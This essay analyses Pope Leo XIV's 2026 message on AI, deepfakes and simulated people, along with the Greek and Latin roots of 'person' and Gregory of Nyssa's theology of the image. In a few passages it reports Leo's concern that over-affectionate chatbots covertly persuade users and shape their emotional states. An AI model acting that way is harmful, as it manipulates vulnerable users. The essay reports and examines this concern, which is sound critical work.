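# Human faces and voices in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 communications message: the argument against deepfakes and simulated people

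## What does the message say?

Pope Leo XIV released the message *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* on 24 January 2026 for the Catholic Church's 60th World Day of Social Communications. It is about artificial intelligence (AI), especially programs that produce human faces and voices or converse as though they were people. Leo holds that God gave people their faces and voices, which show who each person is. He therefore thinks that machines that imitate them interfere with how people come to know one another. He wants people to guide AI, but he does not ask anyone to stop building it.

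World Communications Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met in Rome from 1962 to 1965. In *Inter Mirifica* (Holy See, 1963), a decree on the press, cinema, radio and television, the bishops asked every diocese to set aside one day a year to teach Catholics their responsibilities towards these media, to pray, and to collect money for the Church's own media work. The custom of a papal message, which the decree did not request, began with the first celebration on 7 May 1967. In his *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day* (1967), Paul VI praised the new media for spreading culture and warned that the more powerful they become, the more care their users must take. Popes had written 59 of these messages before Leo's, according to Glatz (2025) in *World Communications Day 2025*, and the early ones dealt with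 television, cinema, video and audio cassettes.

The day falls on the Sunday before Pentecost, which in 2026 was 17 May. The Vatican publishes the text months earlier, usually on 24 January, the feast of Saint Francis de Sales, patron saint of journalists. Catholic News Agency's *Catholics must respond to AI threat to authentic, human communication, Vatican says* (2025) mistakenly gave 24 January as the day itself. Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026) correctly dates the theme's announcement to 29 September 2025, the text to January and the celebration to May. On 17 May, Leo returned to the theme at the Regina Caeli, the noon prayer in St Peter's Square, and called for communication that respects "the truth of the human person", Crux reported. On 21 May, a Vatican conference took up the same theme at the Pontifical Urban University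 in Rome, and Leo received the participants on 22 May, according to the Vatican bulletin *Udienza ai Partecipanti al Convegno internazionale “Custodire voci e volti umani”* (2026).

Leo had a personal stake in the choice of theme. By the time it was announced in September, he was the subject of dozens of deepfake videos, as Angelus News (2025) reported, and the Vatican's communication department had begun warning the public about them two weeks after his election in May 2025. The department's note on the theme, the Dicastery for Communication's *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025), mentions the simulation of voices and faces once, as a way in which AI amplifies disinformation. Leo still discusses disinformation in his January message, but he treats the damage to relationships as the deeper problem.

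The message carries less weight for Catholics than an encyclical, the long teaching letter that popes reserve for major questions. In *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, the journalist Adibuah places special messages among papal addresses, which are the most common kind of papal document and mainly show a pope's pastoral priorities. Encyclicals, he writes, carry significant doctrinal weight, and Catholics owe them "a religious submission of the mind and will", a phrase from the Second Vatican Council. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN puts messages in the lowest group in its ranking of papal documents. But the Council also told Catholics to judge a pope's intention by how often he repeats a teaching, and Leo soon repeated this one in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, two days before World Communications Day, and the Vatican released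 it on 25 May, as the Holy See Press Office announced in *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

As EWTN points out, a single papal document also mixes statements with very different levels of authority. Leo repeats the ancient Christian doctrine that God made human beings in his image, but he also says that chatbots are good at covert persuasion. That is a factual claim, and papal authority has no bearing on whether it is true. Leo cites no study for it, and the message's only footnote refers to a fourth-century bishop.

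Francis (2024) had already addressed AI in an earlier communications message, *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*. He defined deepfakes as plausible but false images, or audio that uses someone's voice to say what that person never said, and added that he had been a target himself. He wrote that simulation has legitimate uses in some fields but becomes "perverse when it distorts our relationship with others and with reality". He asked for a binding international treaty on AI, and he asked how viewers could know whether a video portrays an event or simulates it. Leo also pairs relationships with reality, in one of his section titles. But he starts from the face and voice, which other people can see and hear, whereas Francis started from the heart, which in biblical language is the inner place where a person decides.

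### How programs make faces, voices and conversation

Most image generators learn from a very large collection of captioned pictures. Developers add random noise to each picture and train a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values, to remove it. Given a written request, the trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until it produces a picture that fits. A request for a smiling woman of fifty produces a face that belongs to no real person. To get a picture of a particular woman, the user supplies photographs of her, and the program adjusts the result towards her features. Video generators do the same over many frames and must also keep the face constant from one frame to the next.

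The first deepfakes used an older technique called face swapping. A neural network learns to reduce pictures of two people to a shared code for expression, pose and lighting, and to rebuild each person's face from that code. To make a politician appear to say something, someone films an actor, converts the actor's expressions into the code, and has the network rebuild them with the politician's face.

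Voice cloning relies on a similar separation. A speech generator trained on recordings of many speakers can separate what someone says from how they sound. It computes a numerical profile of one voice from a short sample, including features such as pitch, timbre and accent. The user can then type any sentence and hear it in that voice. The same program can produce a voice that no one has ever had if it is given a different profile.

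Leo also writes about artificial company, including bots, virtual influencers and chatbots. A bot is an automated account or program that takes part in online exchanges, for instance by posting, replying or following other accounts; some only repeat a slogan. A virtual influencer is a computer-made character with a social media following. A marketing team may write the captions, but the character is not a real person. A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a passage continues; developers then train them further to give answers that people rate as good. Leo calls the structure of these models "dialogic, adaptive, mimetic". All three adjectives fit, because the program takes turns, adapts each reply to what the user has just written, and learned its manner from human writing,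 including a great deal of writing about feelings.

### The argument

Leo makes most of his case in five untitled opening paragraphs. Three titled sections follow, on thinking for oneself, simulated relationships and reality, and a possible "alliance" with the technology.

1. A face and a voice are unique to each person. They reveal an identity that no one else has, and they make possible what Leo calls encounter, a meeting in which one person is present to another who is different. He finds support in the Greek and Latin words for "person", which he connects with the face and with sound.

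2. Faces and voices are sacred, because God gave them. In Leo's account God called human beings to life by speaking to them and wanted them as partners in conversation. God's own Word then came to them through the voices of the prophets and at last in the voice and face of Jesus. Leo adds, with a reference to Gregory of Nyssa, that the human face bears a reflection of divine love, so that whoever preserves faces and voices preserves that mark.

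3. AI systems simulate human faces and voices. They also simulate wisdom, knowledge, consciousness, responsibility, empathy and friendship.

4. The simulation therefore reaches further than the supply of information. People meet one another through face and voice, so a machine that imitates these enters "the deepest level of communication", the relationships between human beings.

5. For that reason the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological". In Catholic usage anthropology means an account of what a human being is, and Leo's point is that better software could not by itself meet the challenge. To safeguard faces and voices is in the end to safeguard ourselves.

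6. It follows that people have to guide the technology. Leo accepts its opportunities and rules out stopping innovation. What he fears, a radical change in the "pillars of human civilization", is in his wording something that happens if people fail in the task of preservation, so the outcome depends on them.

A reader who does not believe in God can accept much of this. Anyone can check that faces and voices are unique, that they play a part in how people meet, and that machines can copy them, and these facts already give some reason to worry about relationships. The appeal to God changes the kind of wrong at issue. If a face is only useful for recognising people, copying it is harmful when someone is deceived or hurt, but if a face is sacred, copying it can be wrong even when no harm follows.

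In the third step of his argument, Leo adds empathy and friendship to the list of things machines imitate, though he has so far explained only why faces and voices matter. An ordinary chatbot that exchanges typed messages has neither, so the opening paragraphs do not explain what is wrong with befriending one. Leo gives a different kind of reason later. In his view, a friend has to be someone different from oneself, and an AI system that catalogues a user's thoughts and hands them back surrounds the user with "a world of mirrors", in which everything exists in the user's own image and likeness. The reference to image and likeness is an ironic use of Genesis, where God makes human beings in his image.

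### Stolen likenesses and invented company

Leo discusses both fabricated likenesses of real people, such as deepfakes and voice clones, and simulated people who never existed. The same software can produce both, and he does not mark when he moves from one to the other.

| Place in the text | What Leo writes about | Which of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, fourth paragraph | Simulated faces and voices, empathy and friendship | Both together |
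| "To be or to pretend to be", first two paragraphs | Bots, virtual influencers, persuasive and "affectionate" chatbots, the world of mirrors | Simulated people |
| The same part, fourth paragraph | Parallel "realities" made with our faces and voices | Likenesses of real people |
| "A possible alliance", on lawmakers | Emotional attachment to chatbots | Simulated people |
| "A possible alliance", on education | The habit of treating AI systems as human | Simulated people |
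| The same paragraph, further on | Fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes that use someone's image, face or voice without consent | Likenesses of real people |

The message gives simulated people two full paragraphs and more developed reasoning than it gives deepfakes. Leo describes how an over-affectionate chatbot that is always present and available can become a hidden architect of its user's emotional states and occupy what he calls the sphere of intimacy. He thinks the most vulnerable are most at risk, and he grants that the human manner of these programs can be entertaining. He says very little about the theft of real faces, even though the message's theme was announced while the Vatican was dealing with false videos of him. He hardly goes beyond making the charge and remarking that reality and fiction are getting harder to tell apart. The word "deepfake" occurs once, near the end, in a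 sentence on what people should learn about protecting themselves.

Leo also criticises social media algorithms that maximise engagement, because they reward quick emotion over the effort to understand. He fears that AI will dismantle much of the creative industries and use masterpieces of music, art and literature as training material. He warns that models reproduce the prejudices in their data, and that a handful of companies control systems able to shape behaviour and even rewrite history. He connects these subjects to the main theme by writing that handing our imagination over to machines would mean "hiding our faces and silencing our voices".

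### The Italian and the English

Leo's message exists in several official languages, and the original is Italian. The Holy See Press Office's *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026) prints the Italian with French, English, German and Polish versions. The English is fluent but changes the meaning at several points, three of which affect the argument.

Leo writes in Italian that human beings are not a species made of "algoritmi biochimici" (biochemical algorithms) fixed in advance. The French, German and Polish translators all kept the word "algorithms", but the English version has "biochemical formulas", which turns the sentence into a remark about chemistry. In the original, Leo is denying that a person is the same sort of thing as a computer program, which leads into his next paragraph, on machines that simulate people.

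The following sentence says that each person's vocation shows itself precisely in "comunicazione" with others, which the English translates as "through interaction with others". This is a real loss in a communications message, since Leo ends by calling communication the deepest truth of humanity. The English also uses the same word for what people do with bots and chatbots, where Leo uses the Italian words for interacting and interaction. A reader of the Italian can see that people interact with a bot but fulfil their vocation by communicating with one another.

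The third change makes the English harsher. In the passage about AI fabricating parallel realities, the Italian describes it as "appropriandosi" (appropriating) our faces and voices. The English has "usurping", which suggests seizing a right or a throne. The Italian verb can also imply wrongful taking, so the translators sharpened an existing accusation, but an argument about what a deepfake does to its victim should not rely on the English word. Leo uses the same Italian verb earlier, when he says that human beings have always felt tempted to appropriate the fruit of knowledge without the labour of finding it. The French, German and Polish versions also repeat their verb in both places. In the English, people "acquire" the fruits of knowledge while AI "usurps" faces, which hides the likeness between the two acts.

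The smaller differences between the Italian and English texts mostly concern responsibility. In Italian, Leo describes chatbots as "resi" (made) excessively affectionate, which implies that someone made them so. The English leaves out "resi". In the passage on the world of mirrors, he writes that we let ourselves be robbed of the chance to meet others, but the English has "we are thus robbed". Both omissions weaken the last step of his argument, that the outcome depends on those who design these systems and those who use them. The first sentence of the message is also slightly weaker in English, where face and voice are the "defining elements" of every encounter. In Italian they are its "elemento costitutivo", the thing it consists of.

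Press coverage adds further variants, because Catholic News Service quoted parts of the message in wording that differs from the official English. In the closing appeal, for example, the official version says that we need faces and voices "to speak for people again", while the news agency has them "represent people again". The Italian is odder and more exact than either. Leo wants face and voice to go back to "dire la persona", literally to saying the person.

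## Did the ancient words for "person" mean face and voice?

Leo opens by saying that the ancients understood well that faces and voices reveal who someone is, and he offers two word histories as evidence. He says the ancient Greeks defined the human person with their word for face, *prosopon*, because its parts mean what is before one's gaze. He derives the Latin *persona* from *per-sonare*, "to sound through", and connects it with "the unmistakable sound of someone's voice". The Greek history is partly right, but most scholars reject the Latin one. Leo also omits that both words meant "mask" for centuries.

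### Prosopon

Linguists analyze the word *prosopon* much as Leo does. Günther (2025), in *Begriffsklärung*, a survey of the ancient words for masks, cites a reconstruction in which it means whatever lies opposite another's sight, so that a face is something someone else sees. *Masque antique*, in the *Dictionnaire des théâtres du monde*, goes nearly as far as Leo and calls the *prosopon* an instrument of a relation that people establish by exchanging looks.

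A word's parts show how it was coined, but only texts show how people later used it. The standard Greek–English dictionary, known as LSJ after its editors Liddell, Scott and Jones, cites authors for each sense. Its entry for *πρόσωπον* starts with Homer, who uses it to mean a face, nearly always in the plural, even for one person. Later writers also used the word for the faces of ibises, dogs, horses, fish and the moon.

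| Sense of *prosopon* | Early evidence |
|---|---|
| Face | Homer, eighth or seventh century BC |
| Front of a building | Pindar, early fifth century BC |
| Theatrical mask | Demosthenes (343 BC) and Aristotle; possibly the comic playwright Plato, some decades earlier |
| Character in a book | Polybius, second century BC |
| Person in grammar ("first person") | Dionysius Thrax, second century BC |
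| Individual human being | Philodemus, first century BC |

Günther finds the links between these senses easy to explain. An actor's mask was the face of the role, and a face could stand for the whole human being, as when English speakers talk of new faces at a meeting. But he finds "face" used for a whole human being only in Hellenistic authors, who wrote after the death of Alexander the Great in 323 BC. Communauté Saint-Martin's *La notion chrétienne de personne* (2017) follows Maurice Nédoncelle's 1948 study in dating the sense "individual" to around the beginning of the Christian era.

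The classical Greeks therefore did not define the human person by the face, and Leo has turned a late and fairly casual usage into a definition. Aristotle said that reason, speech and life in a city set human beings apart, and his word for a human being was *anthropos*. In *On the concept of person*, the Catholic theologian von Balthasar (1986) held that Greek and Roman antiquity could not have had a concept of the person in the Christian or modern sense.

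He could have found better support in later Greek. LSJ cites an inscription from Epidaurus that contrasts consoling people *kata prosopon*, in person, with consoling them by decree. In the Greek translation of the Hebrew scriptures, the loaves that priests set out before God are "the loaves of the face". According to a later biographer, the philosopher Bion, who lived around 300 BC, joked bitterly that his father, a former slave, had no *prosopon*, only his master's writing on his face. The writing was a brand, and LSJ takes *prosopon* here to mean legal standing. These examples connect the face with presence and, in Bion's case, with being someone who counts.

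Biblical Greek also uses "face" less favourably. To "accept the face" of someone, a phrase that goes back to Hebrew, came to mean favouritism, where a person's face can mislead a judge. Deuteronomy praises God for not doing this. Paul tells the Thessalonians that he is away from them in face but not in heart.

### Persona

Aulus Gellius recorded the derivation from *per-sonare* in the second century AD, in *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation). He took it from an earlier grammarian, Gavius Bassus, and thought it clever and witty. Bassus argued that a mask encloses the head and face and leaves one narrow passage for the voice, which comes out concentrated and therefore clearer and more resonant. People called the mask a *persona*, he said, because it makes the voice resound.

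The difficulty with deriving *persona* from *sonus* (sound) is that the *o* is long in *persona* but short in *sonus* and *personare*. Latin stresses the second-last syllable when it is long, so Romans said per-SO-na, whereas a word formed from *sonus* should have been PER-so-na. Bassus knew this and replied that the vowel had lengthened when the word was formed, which assumes what he needed to show. Early in the sixth century, the philosopher Boethius repeated the derivation in *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius* and noticed the same problem. He wrote that the link with *sonus* becomes clear if one moves the accent back a syllable.

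Günther reports that scholars generally reject the derivation, and the linguist Grant calls it a folk etymology in *person*, his entry for the World Loanword Database. Scholars have also dropped the idea that Romans made *persona* out of *prosopon*, because nobody can explain how the third syllable disappeared.

The explanation now favoured traces *persona* to Etruscan, the language of Rome's northern neighbours. In the Tomb of the Augurs at Tarquinia, painted in the sixth century BC, an inscription beside a masked figure reads *phersu*. Penn Museum's *Etruscan Athletics* describes him in a black tunic, a pointed red cap and a red mask with a long black beard, holding a dog or wolf on a leash during some kind of violent game. Adding the ending *-na* to *phersu* gives something close to *persona*. In 1929 the historian Franz Altheim argued that *phersu* named the whole demonic figure and that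 *persona* meant a "little phersu". Linguists soon disagreed, and many now read *-na* as a possessive, which would make the *persona* what belongs to the phersu, his mask.

Sources differ on how certain the Etruscan origin is. Von Balthasar thought it "almost universally recognized". The Oxford English Dictionary, as reproduced in Language Lore's *The Pathos of Everyday Life* (2015), is more careful and gives "of unknown origin; perhaps a loanword". The caution seems right, since the case rests on two similar words and two labelled paintings of a masked figure in a single tomb. Casevitz (2016), in *Mètis*, warns against arguing from similar form alone. His example is the Latin *calvus*, bald, which matches a Greek word for beautiful in form, although there is no need to give the two a common root. His warning applies to both *phersu* and *personare*, but *personare* also has the wrong vowel.

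Even if Bassus had been right, his account would not support Leo's idea of an "unmistakable" voice, which Leo added himself. Bassus was writing about acoustics. He says the mask makes any wearer louder and clearer, but he does not suggest that it helps anyone recognise who is speaking.

Before any Christian used the word *persona*, Roman writers had begun to extend it from the stage to what is particular to one human being, though this meaning had nothing to do with the voice. In *On Duties*, written in 44 BC, Cicero says that nature has dressed each of us, as it were, in two *personae*, the reason that all human beings share and the character peculiar to each. *Auctor Personae Meae* (2024), an article on Cicero, argues that being the author of one's own *persona* is more about accepting one's nature and circumstances than adopting a social role.

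### How a role became a someone

Christians needed a word for the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, whom they worshipped as one God. Part of their answer came from ancient critics of Homer or Plato, who asked in whose role the author was speaking in a given line and called such a role a *prosopon*. Joseph Ratzinger, who later became Pope Benedict XVI, told this history in a lecture published in English as *Concerning the notion of person in theology* (Ratzinger, 1990). Early Christian writers asked the same question about Bible passages such as God's words "Let us make man" in Genesis and "The Lord said to my Lord" in Psalm 110. Justin, who died in 165, concluded that when the prophets speak as someone else, God's Word is really speaking, so he no longer treated these roles as a literary device.

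Around the year 200, the North African theologian Tertullian began to develop Latin terms for this idea. He described God as one substance and three *personae*. Greek speakers found this hard to accept. To them *prosopon* could still suggest a part in a play, and a God with three *prosopa* sounded like one actor in three masks. They had already condemned that view as Sabellianism, after the third-century teacher Sabellius.

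Their other candidate was *hypostasis*, literally "what stands underneath", a word for something that really exists. It ruled out mere acting, but many people used it as a synonym for *ousia*, substance, so three hypostases sounded like three gods. In the second half of the fourth century, Basil of Caesarea and his fellow Cappadocians, Gregory of Nazianzus and Gregory of Nyssa, separated the two terms, using *ousia* for what Father, Son and Spirit have in common and *hypostasis* for what is particular to each. Basil insisted that each of the three *prosopa* must also exist in a hypostasis of its own. With that condition, *prosopon* became safe to use, because it now meant someone who really exists.

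Theologians used the same words in the dispute about Christ, where they had to account for one person with two natures, human and divine, rather than the Trinity's three persons with one nature. In 451 the Council of Chalcedon declared that the two natures meet in one *prosopon* and one hypostasis. Boethius wrote his treatise early in the sixth century against Nestorius, who he thought divided Christ into two persons, and Eutyches, who held that Christ had only one nature. To answer both, he had to explain how a person differs from a nature, and his definition of a person became the dominant one in the Middle Ages.

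Boethius defined a person as "the individual substance of a rational nature". "Substance" excludes qualities such as colour or height, which exist only in something else. "Individual" excludes general kinds such as humanity, and "rational" excludes stones and horses. The definition covers a particular human being, an angel or, with some adjustment, each of the three in God. It does not mention a face, a voice or a relationship with anyone else. Boethius repeated the story about resounding masks a few lines later, but he plainly did not think it explained what a person is. He even regretted the word, because he thought the Greek *hypostasis* was much clearer and that Latin speakers had kept a borrowed term for lack of a better one.

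### Persons as relations

Leo's idea of a person owes more to the twentieth century than to Boethius. Ratzinger argued that the concept of person grew out of dialogue, and that the Bible presents "the God who speaks and the human person who is addressed". He held that the persons in God are nothing but relations. The Father is Father only in relation to the Son, and the Son exists wholly from the Father. Ratzinger argued that since Christ shows what a human being is meant to be, human persons also become themselves by turning to others. He therefore judged the concept of an individual substance "entirely insufficient" (quoted in Connor 2006).

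Leo does not name Ratzinger, but his account of a God who creates human beings as partners in conversation is very close to Ratzinger's.

The Greek Orthodox theologian John Zizioulas made a more ambitious claim in *Personhood and Being*, a chapter of his book *Being as Communion* (1985). He argued that the Greeks and Romans saw a *prosopon* or *persona* as something added to a human being, like a role or a legal status, and not as part of what that being fundamentally was. In his account, the Cappadocians changed this by identifying person with hypostasis, so that to exist at all was to be someone in communion with others. Even God, on his reading, exists because the Father freely loves, not because a divine substance has to exist. Zizioulas concluded that the concept of the person is "purely the product of patristic thought", meaning the thought of the early theologians known as the Church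 Fathers.

Historians have attacked the step from the Fathers to this philosophy. Turcescu (2002), in *"Person" versus "Individual", and Other Modern Misreadings of Gregory of Nyssa*, argued that Zizioulas had not convincingly interpreted the Cappadocians, despite quoting them. Papanikolaou (2004) replied to him in *Is John Zizioulas an Existentialist in Disguise?*, but in *From Sophia to Personhood* (2018) he conceded that Zizioulas's theory is "not exactly to be found in the fathers". He traced its central contrast, between the freedom of a person and the necessity of a nature, to the Russian theologian Sergius Bulgakov, who had developed it while engaging with German philosophy. Papanikolaou defends the theory as a legitimate development of what the Fathers began, but that does not make fourth-century texts evidence for it.

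Ratzinger's history has weak points too. He says that *prosopon* originally meant a role or an actor's mask, which the dictionaries contradict. He himself wondered whether the early Christian writers had learned their method from rabbis rather than literary critics. Von Balthasar, who shared his view of the person, observed that Ludwig Feuerbach, an atheist, rediscovered in the nineteenth century that nobody can be a person alone, and that Martin Buber took Feuerbach as his starting point. The relational reading is therefore partly modern among Catholic writers as well.

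None of this makes the relational definition false, but it has a difficulty that Boethius avoids. If relationships make someone a person, a newborn whom everyone has abandoned seems to be less of a person. Ratzinger can answer that God addresses every human being, so nobody is without a relationship, but that answer requires belief in God. Boethius needs only the child's rational nature. His definition also helps with chatbots. A lonely user may feel related to one, and to deny that it is a person, we have to ask something like Boethius's question, whether any individual with a rational nature is there. Leo needs both ideas because he holds that people find themselves through others and that a simulated other does not count.

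### A made face

The mask is more awkward for Leo than the wrong vowel. He invokes two words in defence of real faces and voices, but both once meant an artificial face through which somebody else speaks, which is also a fair description of a deepfake. Bassus's explanation of *persona*, which Leo adopts, depends on the mask, because the voice needs an artificial face to sound through.

The problem is less serious for the Greek word. *Prosopon* meant a real face for centuries before anyone is known to have used it for a mask. Greek speakers also coined a separate word for the mask, *prosopeion*, which the dictionaries collected in BBAW's *προσωπεῖον* trace back to Theophrastus, a pupil of Aristotle. Vervain, a maker of masks for Greek drama, adds that *prosopon* did not suggest covering and concealing, as the English word "mask" does. The mask showed the audience who was on stage. Boethius,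 writing in Latin much later, said that masks hide the actor's face, but also that they let spectators tell Hecuba from Medea, and that people came to be called *personae* because they too are recognisable by their own characteristics. The problem remains for *persona*, which, as far as anyone can tell, meant "mask" first.

The earliest known use of *persona* is in a comedy by Plautus from around 200 BC, in a scene that suits Leo's theme better than anything in his etymology because it is about an impostor. A man disguised as a Persian tricks a pimp called Dordalus into buying a free girl as a slave. When Dordalus finds out, he calls on the gods to destroy that Persian, all Persians and all *personae* as well. Scholars disagree about whether he means masks or the characters who wear them. Either way, the joke works because the audience knows that Dordalus is wearing a mask himself.

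Unlike spectators at a play, who know they are looking at a mask, Dordalus did not know he was looking at a disguise. People who believe a deepfake are in his position. Every Roman mask also had an actor behind it, speaking with his own voice, while a chatbot that presents itself as a friend has no one behind it.

Leo could have used this history to strengthen his contrast between being and pretending to be. The bishops of the fourth century refused to believe in a God who merely played three parts, and they accepted the old word for a role only after tying it to real existence. They had to distinguish someone who is there from someone who only seems to be, as Leo wants his readers to do. But this argument depends on the word's link to masks, which Leo leaves out. It would also have complicated his contrast, because playing a role is not always pretence. Cicero thought that a person's own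 character was a role worth playing well, and Zizioulas suggested that the mask briefly gave the Greek actor a taste of being "a free, unique and unrepeatable entity". An artificial face is therefore not in itself an offence against persons, and an objection to deepfakes has to depend on something more, such as deceiving the viewer or using someone's likeness without consent.

### What a word's origin can prove

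A word's origin is evidence about the people who coined it, and sometimes about what struck them in the thing they were naming, but it cannot show what the thing is. The English word "muscle", for example, comes from the Latin for "little mouse", and we learn nothing about anatomy from that. Thomas Aquinas made the same distinction about *persona* in the thirteenth century, in a passage that von Balthasar quotes. He was answering the objection that a word for stage masks cannot apply to God. Aquinas agreed that the word does not apply to God by its derivation, but held that it applies supremely in the sense it had acquired, a being of a certain dignity.

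Like Leo, the French anthropologist Marcel Mauss relied too heavily on the single word *persona* to represent a long and untidy development. In 1938 he built a history of the self around the word, arguing that a ritual mask became a legal category in Rome. *Comment Marcel Mauss croyait à l'origine romaine de la Civilisation* calls that reconstruction historically unfounded and finds that Mauss's chapter on Rome rests on an intuition.

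Leo can also use Aquinas's distinction against his critics. If his etymology of *persona* is wrong, voices are still distinctive, just as persons are not artificial because the word once meant a mask. But he can no longer claim that the ancients had already understood his point. Anyone can check that faces and voices are unique without knowing Greek or Latin, and Leo bases their sacredness on Genesis.

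## Why does the message call faces and voices sacred?

Leo begins his second paragraph by calling faces and voices sacred because God gave them to us. This cannot be the whole reason, since Christians believe God also gave us other body parts, such as kidneys, that Leo does not call sacred. He sets faces and voices apart through the beliefs that follow in the same passage, about creation, about Jesus and about a reflection of God's love on the human face. Leo does not define "sacred", but in ordinary religious usage a sacred thing belongs to God in some special way, and people may not treat it simply as they please.

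### From a spoken word to a human face

In the first chapter of Genesis, God creates light, plants and sea creatures by speaking, so a spoken word does not by itself set human beings apart. Gregory of Nyssa, in *On the Making of Man*, the fourth-century treatise that Leo cites, marvelled that God made the sun with a word and no planning, but deliberated before making human beings: "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness." Gregory took this deliberation as a sign of human rank. Leo relies instead on the idea that God addressed his word to human beings, which has some support in Genesis. God blesses the fish and the birds aloud, but the text says he spoke "to them" only when he blesses the man and the woman.

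The Italian text from the Holy See Press Office connects God's image and God's call more closely than the English does. In the Italian, God created us in his image by calling us to life ("chiamandoci alla vita"), which suggests that being God's image means being someone he calls. The English translation attaches the call to the gift of faces and voices, so it mentions the image only in passing. Mateo-Seco's *Imágenes de la imagen* finds a similar connection in Gregory, who held that human beings carry within them a call to know and love God because they are his image.

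None of this requires a body, since God could address an angel, who has no face, and people can pray in silence. Leo brings in the body with the incarnation, the belief that God's Word became a human being in Jesus. He writes that the Word first resounded in the voices of the prophets and then became flesh. He cites the opening of the First Letter of John, whose writer claims to have heard, seen and touched the word of life. If God made himself known through a man's voice and face, then human voices and faces can make God known, and Christians have a reason to revere them.

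The letter mentions hands that touched, and Christians believe that God took on a whole human body, so if the incarnation makes any part of us sacred, it should make the whole body sacred, not just the face and voice. Leo can fairly reply that he is writing about communication, and that people came to know Jesus mainly by listening to him and looking at him. But then he is singling out the face and voice for their role in communication, which an unbeliever could also do.

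The argument also has a gap. Jesus was one man, and Leo does not explain in the message why God's presence in that face should make a stranger's face sacred. Leo XIV (2026) filled this gap four months later, in *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"*, by quoting *Gaudium et Spes*, the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world. In it, the Council teaches that the Son of God, in becoming human, joined himself in some way to each one of us. A Catholic who accepts that teaching can conclude that everyone's face is sacred, as the face of Jesus is.

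The incarnation has also encouraged Christians to make images of faces. Eighth-century defenders of icons argued that painters could portray God because he had become visible in Jesus, and a council at Nicaea approved the practice in 787. So the sacredness of a face does not by itself make it wrong to copy one, and may even be a reason to copy it with care.

### What Gregory meant by "face"

Leo names a single authority, Gregory of Nyssa, for the last belief, that God imprinted a reflection of his love on the human face. Gregory was bishop of Nyssa, in what is now Turkey, and wrote *On the Making of Man* around 379 as an Easter gift for his brother Peter. Their elder brother, Basil of Caesarea, had written about the six days of creation but had not reached the creation of human beings, and Gregory wanted to add the missing part.

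Leo cites column 137 in volume 44 of the *Patrologia Graeca*, a nineteenth-century collection of Greek Christian writings. The collection reprints a 1638 edition, according to *Gregorio di Nissa, de hominis opificio 1-13* (Ramelli, 2013), an annotated Italian translation. Behr has since published the first modern critical edition, as *On the Human Image of God*, in *Gregory of Nyssa* (2023).

The footnote has quotation marks around it, but Leo introduces the reference with "cf.", and much of the text is paraphrase.

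| Leo's footnote, in Italian | Gregory's text |
|---|---|
| Being in God's image means that human beings have had a royal character since their creation. | Chapter 4 has a similar sentence. |
| God is love and the source of love, and the Creator put this trait "on our face" too. | Chapter 5: the maker of our nature made this our *prosopon* too. |
| He did so in order that through love, "a reflection of divine love", people may recognise and show their dignity and their likeness to him. | Chapter 5 has no such clause. Gregory goes on to quote Jesus, who said that everyone would know his disciples by their love for one another. |

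The missing clause matters because it contains the word "reflection". In the body of the message, Leo cites Gregory of Nyssa as saying that God imprinted a reflection of divine love on the human face. Gregory's chapter 5, "That Man is a Likeness of the Divine Sovereignty", doesn't mention a reflection or describe love as being *on* the face. In the Greek, Gregory writes that God made love itself our *prosopon*.

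Translators have mostly avoided the word "face" here. The nineteenth-century English translation has "our feature", and Ramelli has "carattere distintivo", a distinguishing characteristic. The Vatican's English translators took over the nineteenth-century wording for this sentence, so their footnote does not mention a face, although it is meant to support a statement about faces. The French translators followed the Italian and put the trait on the face.

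The rest of the chapter shows fairly clearly that Gregory did not mean the bodily face. He first denies that God's beauty consists in any shape or colour. He then compares God to a painter who makes a portrait of himself, using virtues where a human painter uses pigments. The portrait contains purity, freedom from passion, blessedness and distance from evil, rather than colours such as red, white and the touch of black "that paints the eyebrow and the eye". The remark about love comes a few lines later. Love is our *prosopon* in the way that a painted face is the face of a portrait, because people can tell from it whose likeness they are looking at. Gregory then quotes a saying of Jesus that is also about being known by one's love.

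Ramelli draws the same conclusion in a note. She writes that Gregory locates the image in the moral and spiritual sphere, not in physical appearance, so every human being is equally God's image. Chapter 16 supports Leo's reading even less. There Gregory places human nature midway between God and the animals. He counts reason as the divine part and assigns "our bodily form and structure", with its division into male and female, to the animal part.

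Leo could have found his idea of reflection in chapter 12, where Gregory describes the mind as a mirror that receives the beauty of God, and the bodily nature it governs as "a mirror of the mirror". On that account, a face can indirectly show something of God if the mind behind it is turned towards him. This is close to Leo's claim, but it makes the reflection depend on how a person lives. In *Architect of the Image*, Ludlow (2025) notes how hard it is to translate such a rhetorically sophisticated work. The pun on *prosopon* is a good example, because "feature" drops the reference to the face and "on our face" loses Gregory's point.

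### Can the mark be lost?

Gregory's next sentence is awkward for Leo. If love is absent, Gregory writes, "the whole stamp of the likeness is transformed". Ramelli's Italian uses a stronger verb, meaning that the stamp is twisted out of shape. Leo leaves the sentence out and calls the reflection of God's love "indelible".

A person may have the image of God without showing it. Gregory writes in chapter 12 that when a mind turns away from the good, the image is "no longer seen" in the person. In chapter 16 he adds that the first human being and the last bear the image equally, since all of them have the power to understand and deliberate. On this reading, loveless people would keep the image but stop showing it. Earlier in chapter 16, however, he says that an imitation which departs from its subject becomes something else, "and no longer an image of the subject".

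Gregory also thought that the damage could be repaired. Ludlow's *Christian formation and the body-soul relationship in Gregory of Nyssa* quotes a passage in which Christ becomes an image of the invisible God "in order to remake you as an image of God" and leads people back towards "whatever you were from the beginning". If Christ has to remake the image, it has been badly damaged, and "indelible" could mean only that God's intention for each person survives.

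Benedict XVI (2007) offered a gentler picture in a talk on Gregory. He said that nobody reaches full likeness to God, and that perfection consists in continuing toward it. God has planted seeds of good in people and keeps working on them, as a sculptor files and polishes a block. If what lasts in people is a beginning, they still have something to do, which fits Leo's remark that God gave us the reflection so that we might fully live our humanity through love.

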